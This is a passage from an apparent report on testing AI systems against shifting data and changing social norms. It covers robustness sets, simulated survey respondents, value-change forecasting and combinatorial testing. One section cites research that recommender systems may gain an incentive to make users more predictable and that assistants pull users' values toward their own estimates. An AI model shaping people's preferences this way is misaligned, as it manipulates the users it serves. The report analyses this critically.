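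Limiting only the size of a shift can still allow implausible shifts. Thams, Oberst and Sontag therefore ask the assessor to specify which mechanisms may change, and by how much, in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022). They call the resulting collection of distributions a parametric robustness set. In their main example, a model predicts whether a patient is sick from a laboratory result and from whether a doctor ordered the test. The order is itself a clue, because doctors order the test for about 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones.

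The set describes changes in doctors' habits through the log-odds of ordering a test. If $p$ is the old probability and $p'$ the new one, then

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\delta_0+\delta_1 Y,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. The number $\delta_0$ changes testing for everyone, and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for the sick. With $\delta_0=-1.05$ and $\delta_1=0$, testing falls to about 49% of sick patients and 11% of healthy ones.

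The model is 75% accurate under the original habits. Thams and colleagues illustrate how an assessor might narrow the set with doctors' help, by showing them the worst case each time and excluding whatever they find unrealistic:

| Changes allowed | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in testing | All healthy patients tested and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any general change, but a limited extra change for the sick | Nobody tested | 50% |
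| A general change only, with testing falling by at most 20 percentage points | Testing falls from 50% to 30% of patients | 69% |

The first exclusion is easy to defend because no hospital would test only its healthy patients. The second is harder to defend, since a recall or a supply failure could stop testing altogether. Each exclusion makes the model look better, so a developer who wants it to pass has a reason to keep excluding cases. The assessor should record why she ruled out each case so that others can challenge her reasons.

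With one or two parameters, she could find the worst case by trying all the values. A larger experiment had 31 parameters, so the team used a faster method. They used the old data to estimate the slope and curvature of the loss when all the parameters are zero. These estimates give a quadratic approximation of the loss, and a computer can find its maximum within a given distance of zero almost instantly.

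Thams and colleagues tried this on a model that classifies computer-generated faces as male or female. The search found a set of small changes that cut accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical case, baldness became more common among older women and less common among men, and fewer women wore lipstick. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much. The quadratic estimate of accuracy was close for the shifts the search found, at 86.3%. For shifts five times as large, it was far too low, at 46.6% compared with a true accuracy of 64.8%.

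"True" here means measured on more faces from the same generator. The experiment shows that the search works if the assessor has listed the right mechanisms. Thams and colleagues warn of false confidence if she leaves out an important one. Stammel and colleagues could compare their redrawn X-rays with real ones, but they chose each shift in advance and did not search for the worst one.

### Moving cases as well as reweighting them

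Every shift so far has changed only how often existing cases occur. But a scanner that becomes slightly miscalibrated, or a general rise in prices, changes the cases themselves. Distances based on optimal transport can include such changes. They measure the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of earth.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine the two kinds of change. In one version of their measure, changing a case from $x$ to $x'$ and multiplying its weight by $w$ costs

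$$\theta_1\,w\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+\theta_2\,(w\log w-w+1).$$

Stability is then the smallest average penalty that brings the loss up to the limit. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, cases can't move and the measure reduces to the KL version. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, cases can move but their weights stay fixed. Someone has to choose values in between, and the choice can change which system looks best. When the team predicted the incomes of people in California, models trained to resist small changes in the inputs were more stable when the penalty for moving cases was low, while models trained to concentrate on their worst cases were more stable when the penalty for reweighting was low.

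The team also allowed only one feature to change at a time, to find the features a model was most sensitive to. For income prediction, the top five included a racial category, "American Indian". When they checked accuracy by race, a neural network that was right 82% of the time overall was right only 72% of the time for the group with the lowest accuracy. The search had therefore pointed to a real weakness, but in data from the same source as the training data. The experiments on health insurance and COVID-19 deaths also took training and evaluation cases from the same pool, so they provide no evidence about later years.

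Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, built a testing bench on a related distance, the Wasserstein distance. The assessor picks a feature and a new average for it, and the bench computes the smallest shift in the data that produces that average. For a simple average, every case moves by the same amount. To raise the average price of groceries from \$4 to \$5, for example, the bench adds \$1 to every price. Reweighting would instead make expensive products more common.

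Monteiro and Loubes tested 21 levels of change for each feature, setting its average at points from its 5th to its 95th percentile. Brightening pictures of clothes changed almost 20% of an image classifier's answers, while darkening them changed few. Changing age or years of education altered nearly 10% of income predictions. These figures don't show how many predictions became wrong, because nobody knows the right answers for made-up people. If everyone in the data becomes 20 years older, some of their incomes ought to change, so a model whose predictions all stayed the same would be worse than one that changed some of them.

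A small change can still produce unlikely people, even though the bench is meant to keep the altered data realistic. When only age changes, everyone gets older by the same number of years but keeps the same job and marital status. This kind of distance also depends on the units, so a change of one year counts the same as a change of one dollar unless the assessor rescales the features first.

### New products, plausibility and very large losses

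Reweighting old data never creates a new kind of input. If plant-based sausages account for even one request in a thousand next June, the KL divergence from February's requests is infinite, because nobody requested them in February. Namkoong and colleagues think this restriction matters little in practice, since they apply the measure to losses, and the losses on new cases will usually fall within the range already seen. This is true of the sausages, where a wrong suggestion has a loss of 1, as it does for existing products. But a stability computed from groups of existing products leaves the sausages out entirely. Transport can move a case to a new price or brightness, but there is no obvious distance from a pork sausage to a product that nobody has sold.

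The search can cover some changes in the standard for a right answer. If 2% of customers already reject caged eggs, reweighting can make them a majority, provided the assessor doesn't first average the loss over all egg buyers. If no customers do yet, reweighting can't represent the change, and neither can moving cases, because Blanchet and colleagues give any change to a right answer an infinite penalty.

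The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how likely it is. In the grocery example, party food rising from 10% to 27% of requests is as large a shift as the same rise in cleaning and paper goods, but the first might happen every December and the second only in a pandemic.

KL divergence can be used to bound the probability of a bad result occurring by chance. If the distribution stays the same, the probability that $m$ independent requests have an average loss of $c$ or more is at most $e^{-mI_c}$. For a service with a 5% error rate, the probability of 10% errors over 1,000 requests is therefore at most about one in a billion. These odds don't apply to real shifts, which are caused by events. Instacart's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% within weeks. If its accuracy measure was the share of correct predictions, the fall required a KL divergence of at least 0.41, and by the formula, the probability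 of such a result over just 100 orders is less than one in $10^{17}$.

Transport distances have the same problem. Statisticians can choose a distance large enough to contain, with high confidence, the distribution that produced their sample, but this allows only for sampling error, not for later change. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds that the high-probability guarantee for the true distribution no longer follows if someone sets the distance by rule of thumb. An assessor can make a stability figure more useful by translating it back into a mix of requests, such as 27% cleaning and paper goods, and comparing that mix with the most extreme ones on record.

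Estimates also become unreliable when the limit is far above the current average loss. The formula averages $e^{\lambda\ell}$ over the test cases, and $\lambda$ rises with the limit until a handful of the largest losses determine the result. Namkoong and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this problem for losses with roughly exponential tails. With a moderate limit, quadrupling the number of test cases halves the error, as in ordinary statistics. If refunds average \$1 and the limit is \$4, halving the error in the worst case takes at least 16 times as many test cases.

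At an even higher limit, the estimate can fail completely. Among 1,000 such orders, the largest refund will usually be about \$7. Reweighting these orders cannot raise the average above the largest refund, so for a limit of \$10 the estimated stability is infinite, although the true value is about 6.7. An assessor who trusted the estimate would conclude that no change in the mix of orders could raise the average refund to \$10.

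## Simulating people whose preferences and norms change

A search for damaging shifts can represent a new standard for right answers only if some customers in the old data already follow it. If nobody follows the standard yet, the assessor has to simulate the customers, and people are harder to simulate than weather or sensors. A cold spell raises demand for electricity without changing the laws of physics, and a broken thermometer doesn't change the real temperature. When people's norms change, they may request different things and also judge the same answers differently. Unlike the weather, people also react to the system.

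Suppose plant-based products make up 10% of the grocery service's replacement requests. When plant-based sausages are out of stock, the service suggests pork sausages at a similar price, and at first only 10% of the customers concerned reject them. Over the next year, more of these customers come to see meat as unacceptable in place of a plant-based product, until 80% reject it. They still order the same products from the same shops. If the service gets 4% of all other requests wrong, its total error rate rises from

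$$0.9\times 4\% + 0.1\times 10\% = 4.6\%\quad\text{to}\quad 0.9\times 4\% + 0.1\times 80\% = 11.6\%.$$

Monitoring only the requests would show no difference between the two years. Records of rejected suggestions would show the change, but only after customers had begun rejecting them. An assessor might learn of it earlier by asking simulated customers.

### How a language model stands in for a respondent

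Researchers describe a person or group in a prompt, such as a 50-year-old woman with a degree and a medium income, and have a language model answer a survey question as that person or group would. They repeat this for enough invented people to match a real population, then compare the spread of answers with the spread in a real survey. Some descriptions contain only a few demographic traits, while others include hundreds of the person's earlier answers.

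A model's close match with a past survey is weak evidence that it will match a future one, because its training data may have included the results. Much of the research measures only this kind of match. Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs*, trained separate models to represent the populations of five countries and scored them partly on opinion surveys that were already complete. The models did 8.59% better on average than the best alternative. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that a model trained on survey answers can also predict rounds of a survey that were not in its training set, but leaves open whether such models can capture opinions that change over time.

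Even a match with a past survey means little unless the model beats a simpler method. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four language models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. It used 10 questions from an American social survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about work, religion, politics and morality. On the American questions, the models at best equalled the table at predicting individuals' answers. On the international questions, all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

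The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, but greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better in this respect. A company using the simulated answers to choose which customer group to target would have picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. The grocery service could likewise conclude that young city-dwellers reject meat and older country people accept it, when the real difference is slight. Chen and colleagues tested only demographic descriptions, so richer ones might do better.

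### Surveys taken after the training data end

A model cannot have memorised the answers to a survey that has not yet been carried out. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas et al., 2026) tested GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, on a yearly survey of adults in and around Baltimore. The researchers gave the model a demographic profile of each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, along with that person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey or used new scales. The researchers registered its predictions on 8 July 2026, before the survey began, and 1,161 residents later gave the real answers.

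The main test was whether the model could order the questions correctly, for instance from lowest to highest average answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's order and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the real answers come from a sample, the last column shows how well two random halves of the real respondents agreed with each other.

| What the questions were ranked by | Model and real answers | Two halves of real respondents |
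|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Variation in the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

For average answers, two statistical baselines built from the 2025 data scored only 0.22 and 0.19. The model's typical error in the average was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some errors were large. The model predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, when the real figure was 37.5%. It also predicted that people walked a few times a week, when they reported walking a few times a month.

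The simulation did poorly on political leaning partly because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that their real order was mostly noise. That doesn't explain why the simulated residents agreed with one another too much, with an average variance of 0.06 against 0.10 among real people. Training the model on an earlier year's answers raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.44, but the simulated answers still varied too little. This is a serious fault in a simulation of changing norms, because only a small minority may now hold a norm that most people will hold in five years.

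Bafna and colleagues tested new questions, not whether the answers to old ones would change. Most opinions in Baltimore had probably changed little in a year, so a model that captured the city's opinions well in 2025 could do well in 2026 without forecasting any change. In a harder test, researchers would register a forecast of how answers to a question will change before asking it again, then compare the forecast's accuracy with that of assuming no change.

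Thinner descriptions have given worse results. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a June 2025 test in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received only the demographic traits and party identity of 1,500 Americans. The model's estimate of President Trump's approval was off by about four points, but errors for subgroups reached 30 points. The test also included a question on an issue newer than the model's training data. Verasight reports that accuracy fell quickly on questions other than presidential approval and party vote. The company runs surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

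Experiments have produced more encouraging evidence. In a *Nature* study described by QUT, an Australian university, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the results of 70 American experiments involving almost 120,000 people. According to Bafna and colleagues, the predicted effects were systematically too large. These experiments compare how people respond to different messages at about the same time, so predicting their results doesn't show that a model can follow a norm as it changes over several years.

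An assessor can improve a simulation by combining it with some real answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) finds that as few as 100 real answers can correct simulated estimates to within 5% bias. It recommends using most of them to measure and correct the simulation's error, and fewer for training. The grocery service could ask 100 customers today whether they would accept pork sausages. Next year's answers don't exist yet, so the assessor would have to assume that the simulation's error will be the same then as it is now.

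### Forecasting how values change

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, tried to forecast change directly. They used three rounds of the World Values Survey, conducted in 2006, 2011 and 2017 in the United States and in 2007, 2012 and 2018 in China. They divided respondents by sex, age, education and income into 23 American and 28 Chinese groups, and represented each group by its most common answer. The models learned from the change between the first two rounds and predicted the third.

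The team compared three methods. The basic one gives a model only the group's traits, the year and the question. The second also provides the group's previous answer and trains the model on past changes. The third adds the likely effects of three relevant events, which a program selects from lists of 595 American and 1,107 Chinese events. Scores run up to 100, with partial credit for near misses on questions that use a ten-point scale. These are the results of the models that did best on questions asked in all three rounds:

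| Method | China (Qwen3-14B) | United States (GLM4-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 59.8 | 54.1 |
| Previous answer added | 71.2 | 76.1 |
| Previous answer and events added | 81.8 | 80.2 |

Across all the models they trained, the largest gain over the basic method was 30.9 points on these questions and 34.0 points on questions that first appeared in the second round. It is hard to tell how much of this is forecasting, because two of the methods include the previous answer in the prompt and a model could score well by copying it. If 80% of the groups' answers stayed the same, copying would get 80% right. Pi and colleagues don't report a copying baseline, and OpenAI's replay tests showed that assuming no change can be hard to beat. On the newer Chinese questions, adding events raised Qwen3-14B's score only from 83.0 to 83.4.

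The forecasts also benefited from hindsight. To predict American answers in 2017, the third method used events from 2012 to 2016, which nobody could have listed in 2011. The choice of events matters a lot. Without extra training, Qwen3-14B scored 67.3 on the repeated Chinese questions with no events, 72.2 with well-chosen events and 49.6 with random ones. An assessor who guessed the wrong events could therefore get a worse forecast than if she had used none. The models are also years newer than the surveys they predict, so their training data may include reports of the results.

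Some of the change the models had to predict may be due to chance. The American group whose values appeared to change most, young women with a middle level of education and a high income, contained seven people in the second round and 18 in the third. The most common answer can also stay the same despite a change that matters to the grocery service. If the share of customers who reject meat rose from 10% to 45%, the majority would still accept it, but the service's total error rate would rise from 4.6% to 8.1%.

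In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied moral change over a much longer period. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, mostly in English, and used it to train two sizes of Llama 3, a Meta language model, for each century from the 13th to the 21st. Each of the 18 resulting models stands in for the people of its century. The researchers scored the models' answers to a questionnaire on 19 dimensions, which cover moral rules, values and views of the world. Another model, representing an AI system, then learns from each century's preferences in turn.

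Qiu and colleagues compared a system that follows each century's preferences with systems that extrapolate them. If people preferred answer B with strength 1 in one century and answer A with strength 1 in the next, a straight line predicts that they will go on to prefer A with strength 3. The best results came from direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

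| Strategy | Matching current values (maximum 8) | Anticipating later values (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Following | 7.03 | 31.68 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 |

Following the present was slightly better than extrapolating, even at anticipating later values. Extrapolation did better under an alternative training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scoring 29.49 at best while following scored 23.25. But this method sometimes destroyed the system's ability to follow instructions, and none of its scores reached 31.68. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

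The historical models are also weak stand-ins for real people. All of them started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. When asked about God and the king, the large 13th-century model gave the answer that many monarchies consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and that extrapolation can strengthen or weaken an existing moral idea but has no obvious way to produce a new one.

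Another approach is to let simulated people talk to each other and see where their values end up. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) describes some 3,900 conversations among about 1,200 simulated people, who were assigned values from the World Values Survey and discussed topics such as the retirement age. Another language model judged which values they expressed. Under the stricter of two criteria, only 32% to 45% expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, depending on which model played them. Just 2% to 6% then drifted over later conversations. The share with moderate positions on both of the survey's main value scales fell from 19.8% at assignment to between 6.6% and 13.0%. Most of this fall reflects the models' failure to play the moderates they were given, so an assessor would be wrong to take it as a forecast that moderates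 will disappear.

*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a better result for average opinion. Its agents, built on the language model Mistral-7B, closely tracked the average view in online data about COVID-19 and an election, while four older mathematical models underestimated how much that view changed. But tracking an average is easier than getting each group right, and the grocery service needs to know which customers will reject its suggestions.

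### When the system changes the preferences it is judged by

Most of these simulations leave out the system under assessment, although its suggestions can affect later results, for example by changing which customers remain in the records. Suppose 1,000 customers buy plant-based products, 300 of them reject meat, and half of those 300 leave for another service. The rejection rate among the remaining customers falls from 30% to about 18%. The service appears to have improved, although its suggestions are the same and nobody has changed their mind.

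A system can also change what people want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites research on recommender systems, which choose products, videos or posts for each user. According to that research, feedback loops amplify users' existing preferences, and a system may acquire an incentive to make its users more predictable. The paper also cites experiments with language models. In one, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model shifted their views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

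The team built a mathematical model of a person who uses an AI assistant while society changes. Let $V$ be the person's values, $M$ the assistant's estimate of them, and $E$ the values that would suit current conditions best. Then

$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M).$$

The number $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its estimate, $w$ is how quickly the person learns from the surroundings, and $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates. If $E$ moves at a constant speed $v$, all three eventually move at that speed. The assistant then trails the person by $v/\lambda$, and the person trails $E$ by

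$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the paper's default settings ($v=0.002$, $w=0.05$ and $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$), the person's lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant's influence. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.5, the lag grows to 0.24. But the gap between the person and the assistant is 0.02 whatever the value of $\alpha$. A test that only compares the assistant with its user's current values would therefore give the same good result however far both had fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, since the close match also encourages people to keep using the assistant.

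The norms themselves may depend on what people think. In an extension of the model, institutions adjust to public opinion at a rate $\kappa$, and the long-run speed of change becomes

$$\frac{v}{1+\frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

If institutions adjust as quickly as individuals learn, norms change at half the speed they would under outside conditions alone. Adding an assistant with $\alpha=\lambda$ lowers this fraction from a half to a third. A forecast of customers' norms that ignored a widely used system could therefore be wrong about how fast they will change, even if it was right about everything else.

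These results follow from the equations, and the team did not fit the model to data about real people. The model assumes that the assistant pulls its user only towards the past, but a grocery service that promotes new plant-based products could speed up a change. An assessor could estimate the direction and strength of the pull by randomly assigning customers different suggestions and comparing what they choose unprompted a few months later.

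*ProgressGym* tests feedback by having the stand-ins for historical people learn partly from the AI system's output. With direct preference optimisation, extrapolating two centuries ahead with a curve scored 38.96 out of 45, compared with 36.65 for following. With the alternative training method, following scored 38.65 and both kinds of extrapolation broke down before the end. These results make it hard to tell which strategy is better.

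Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence on a person, and speeding up its learning, whenever the person's values are far from $E$. In their simulations, this lets people adapt faster after a sudden change. Doing this in practice requires knowing $E$, which nobody can measure without first deciding which norms suit the new conditions.

### Which norms to test against

When a plant-based product is out of stock, the grocery service might follow a rule of suggesting meat or a rule of suggesting only plant-based replacements. Of the customers concerned, 12% reject the plant-based replacements because of their price or taste. Suppose 10% reject meat today, 40% are forecast to reject it next year, and the assessor thinks anything up to 80% is possible.

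| Norm used in the test | Customers who reject meat | Total errors if the service suggests meat | Total errors if it suggests only plant-based products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Predicted | 40% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Upper end of the range | 80% | 11.6% | 4.8% |

With a limit of 5%, both rules pass under today's norm, and the rule that suggests meat does slightly better. Only the plant-based rule passes under the other two norms.

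The main argument for using today's norms is that the assessor can measure them by surveying real customers, and others can repeat the survey. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast norms better than by assuming no change, so a predicted norm may add more error than it removes. Today's customers also have some claim to a service that respects their current views. But Qiu and colleagues argue that a system built around current norms may help to preserve them, including moral mistakes that few people yet recognise. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that people whose values change should give weight to their past, present and expected future values when choosing. They also cite L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform people's values, and that tying people to their present values may prevent such experiences. But Paul also holds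 that people can't fully know beforehand what a transformative experience will be like, which makes it harder for an assessor to predict the values that will follow.

The simplest argument for using predicted norms is that the buyer of a certificate wants to know how the system will perform later. Next year's customers will judge next year's suggestions, so a correct forecast of their norms gives the relevant error rate. This argument treats the norm as a fact about customers, whether or not they are right. Qiu and colleagues go further and propose training AI systems towards predicted future values, so that the systems don't hold back moral progress. That requires a reason to think the later values are better. Someone in Germany in 1925 who correctly foresaw the racial laws of 1935 would have had no reason to adopt the values behind them. Qiu and colleagues say that they assume no particular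 direction of moral progress, yet their test of anticipation gives extra weight to later centuries, and they call the result a measure of progress.

Acting on a predicted norm can also make the prediction impossible to check. If the service stops suggesting meat because it expects customers to object, it will collect no more data on how many would accept. It could keep suggesting meat to a small random sample of customers, though this would annoy some of them.

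Testing against a range of norms avoids relying on a single forecast and shows where the verdict changes. Here the meat rule fails once more than 14% of the customers concerned reject meat, which is only slightly above today's 10%. A range can also represent people who disagree now. Tomašev and colleagues show how strong social pressure can draw two groups with ideal values of $+1$ and $-1$ to an average of 0, which suits neither group. A test based on the average customer could likewise favour a service that suits neither side of a disagreement. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow principles that vary with context and community.

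Someone still has to choose the ends of the range, and every rule fails if the range is wide enough. If it included a future in which a fifth of these customers reject any replacement, the plant-based rule would have an error rate of at least 5.6%. The assessor may also want to leave out a norm that she thinks is likely but wrong. For instance, customers might stop caring whether a suggestion contains an allergen that would harm a guest, and a service that met their new standard would be more dangerous. She should record that she excluded the norm on ethical grounds, so that nobody mistakes its absence for a forecast that it won't arise. For the sausages, the service could more simply ask each customer whether meat is acceptable, but the developer has to know that the question matters before customers start to object.

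## Why simulation cannot cover every possible future

An assessor who has tested the grocery service against shortages, changed requests and several possible norms still can't simulate every future it could meet, because there are too many. Faster computers would let her run more simulations, but she still couldn't be sure that she had listed every condition that matters. Even with a complete list, she wouldn't know how likely each future is.

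### Counting the combinations

Suppose a simulation varies ten factors, such as demand for staples, delivery delays, prices and the share of customers who reject meat, and each factor has five levels from mild to severe. That makes $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take about 18.6 years. A thousand computers working in parallel would finish within a week, but with fifteen factors they would need about 58 years.

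The order of events can matter too. If a delivery strike comes after a week of panic buying rather than before it, shops start the strike with empty shelves. Ten events can happen in $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ different orders.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues) examines a small version of this problem. It tests whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. Four options have 24 possible orders. The team tested six, chosen so that any three options appear in every order relative to one another. For some questions, the model changed its answer in at least half of the reordered versions.

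### Testing every pair of conditions

Engineers use a similar shortcut for combinations. In pairwise testing, they choose a small set of runs that includes every pair of levels at least once. With three factors at two levels each, there are eight combinations, but four runs are enough:

| Run | Demand | Stock records | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Up to date | On time |
| 2 | Normal | Out of date | Late |
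| 3 | Surge | Up to date | Late |
| 4 | Surge | Out of date | On time |

If the service fails whenever its stock records are out of date and deliveries are late, run 2 will reveal the problem. But the service would pass all four runs if it fails only when a surge, out-of-date records and late deliveries coincide.

The number of runs saved grows quickly with the number of factors. For five factors with three levels each, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduce 243 combinations to 15 runs. For the assessor's ten factors, 50 well-chosen runs can cover all 1,125 pairs of levels in less than an hour, but they contain at most 40% of the 15,000 possible combinations of three levels.

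How much this matters depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, summarises studies of software failures from 1999 to 2004. One or two factors caused most failures, and all or nearly all involved no more than six. NIST therefore considers pairs insufficient and recommends covering every combination of four to six factors. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods can find almost as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. For the grocery service, covering every combination of six factors would take at least 15,625 runs, or about 11 days.

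These findings come from conventional software, where a programmer may have written a faulty rule for a specific case, such as an altitude of 0 together with a low volume. A neural network has no written rules of this kind. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes it as an assumption of the method that most failures involve only a few factors.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what pairwise testing misses in models that answer questions about photographs. They altered the photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations for each question. In one case, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "brown" when both changes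 were made.

Among the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly both unaltered and under every single alteration, 28.7% failed under at least one combination. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8%. Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test:

| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
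| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of settings | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Those that most often broke three other models | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise testing did better than chance but missed over 40% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest alterations worked better, though many failures occurred at slightly lower strengths. All these models are small, and larger ones may fail less often or in different places.

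### Factors that nobody listed

Even if the assessor ran all 9,765,625 combinations, every factor missing from her list would stay at its usual level. If one more factor with five levels matters, she would have tested a fifth of the combinations, and if three more matter, 0.8%. Her results would look equally complete in both cases.

More computing power lets the assessor run more simulations, but it doesn't add factors to them. Mukundan and colleagues make a related point about hiring systems, which is that fitting a model to recorded data can't establish that the records include everything relevant. Someone who knows the job has to notice that, for example, the quality of supervision is missing. Similarly, a shop manager might tell the assessor that a product recall can remove half a shelf overnight. The assessor could also ask a language model for factors, and its suggestions might well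 include some she had missed. But she can't confirm from either source that the list is complete.

Some factors don't exist until people start using the system, so a list of factors based on the intended use would leave them out. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, as an example of new or unintended uses that appear only after release.

### Why an average over scenarios is not a failure rate

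Suppose the list is complete, and the service fails in only one of the eight combinations above: a surge with out-of-date records and late deliveries. That is 12.5% of the scenarios, but the share of days on which the service fails depends on how often the three problems coincide. If each problem occurs on 5% of days, independently of the others, all three coincide on 0.0125% of days. If half of all surges also bring the other two problems, the figure is 2.5%, or 200 times as high. The simulation gives the same results in both cases because it contains no information about how often the problems occur together.

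A summary figure can depend heavily on what the assessor counts. On questions that had passed every alteration applied alone, Qwen2.5-VL failed only 0.5% of the combined tests, yet 28.7% of those questions failed at least once. Neither number is the error rate users would experience, because nobody measured how often a given blur and a given typing error occur together in real use.

Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a system misbehave, can also find failures without showing how common they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) therefore define a distribution of prompts and estimate how rare a failure is within it. Their program turns random numbers into prompts and measures how bad each reply is, for example by its length. It keeps the prompts with the worst replies, generates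 similar prompts whose replies are at least as bad, and repeats the process.

If each round keeps the worst tenth of the prompts, and after three rounds 40% of the prompts produce a reply beyond the chosen limit, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times 0.4$, or 0.04%. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for such replies to occur by chance. But in tests on 12 models, the estimates varied greatly with the distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn that the estimates don't measure how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

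An assessor can get realistic weights for the recent past by replaying real conversations. Those weights may no longer hold after an outside event, or after the service's own suggestions change what customers ask for.

### Estimating the share of unseen requests

An assessor can estimate how much her records leave out, provided that conditions stay the same. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, uses the kinds of request that appear exactly once. If $f_1$ is the number of such kinds and $n$ the number of requests, the estimated probability that the next request is of an unseen kind is

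$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 10,000 requests to the grocery service include 120 kinds that occur only once, the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 1.2%. This is because an assessor who removes one request at random has a 1.2% chance of picking one of those 120, whose kinds don't appear among the other 9,999. The next request has about the same chance of being of a new kind, provided that requests arrive independently and their distribution stays the same.

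*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about $0.62/n$, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 requests, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. The estimate of 1.2% already exceeds the 1.04% ceiling on new inputs calculated earlier for a service with a 4% error rate and a 5% limit. So even if the world stayed the same, the assessor couldn't guarantee that limit without knowing something about how the service handles unseen requests.

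The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If "a replacement for eggs" is one kind, the assessor has probably seen nearly every kind already. If each combination of brand, customer and day of the week is a separate kind, almost every request is unique and the estimate approaches 100%.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in recordings from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking. One set of 1,533 recordings covered 14 activities. When the team also separated these recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity, there were 78 groups, with fewer examples in each. When they divided wearable data even more finely, about 95% of the recordings were in groups with fewer than five examples. The assessor should choose groups within which the service's error rate is roughly constant, since the purpose is to find requests whose error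 rate she doesn't know.

The main limitation is the assumption that requests will keep arriving as before. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states it formally: all observations are independent draws from a single distribution. If the new plant-based products from the earlier example come to make up a tenth of requests, the share of requests of unseen kinds is

$$10\%+90\%\times 1.2\%\approx 11.1\%,$$

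about nine times the estimate. A backtest of the estimate would show how much novelty outside changes had added in the past, though a future launch could add more.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

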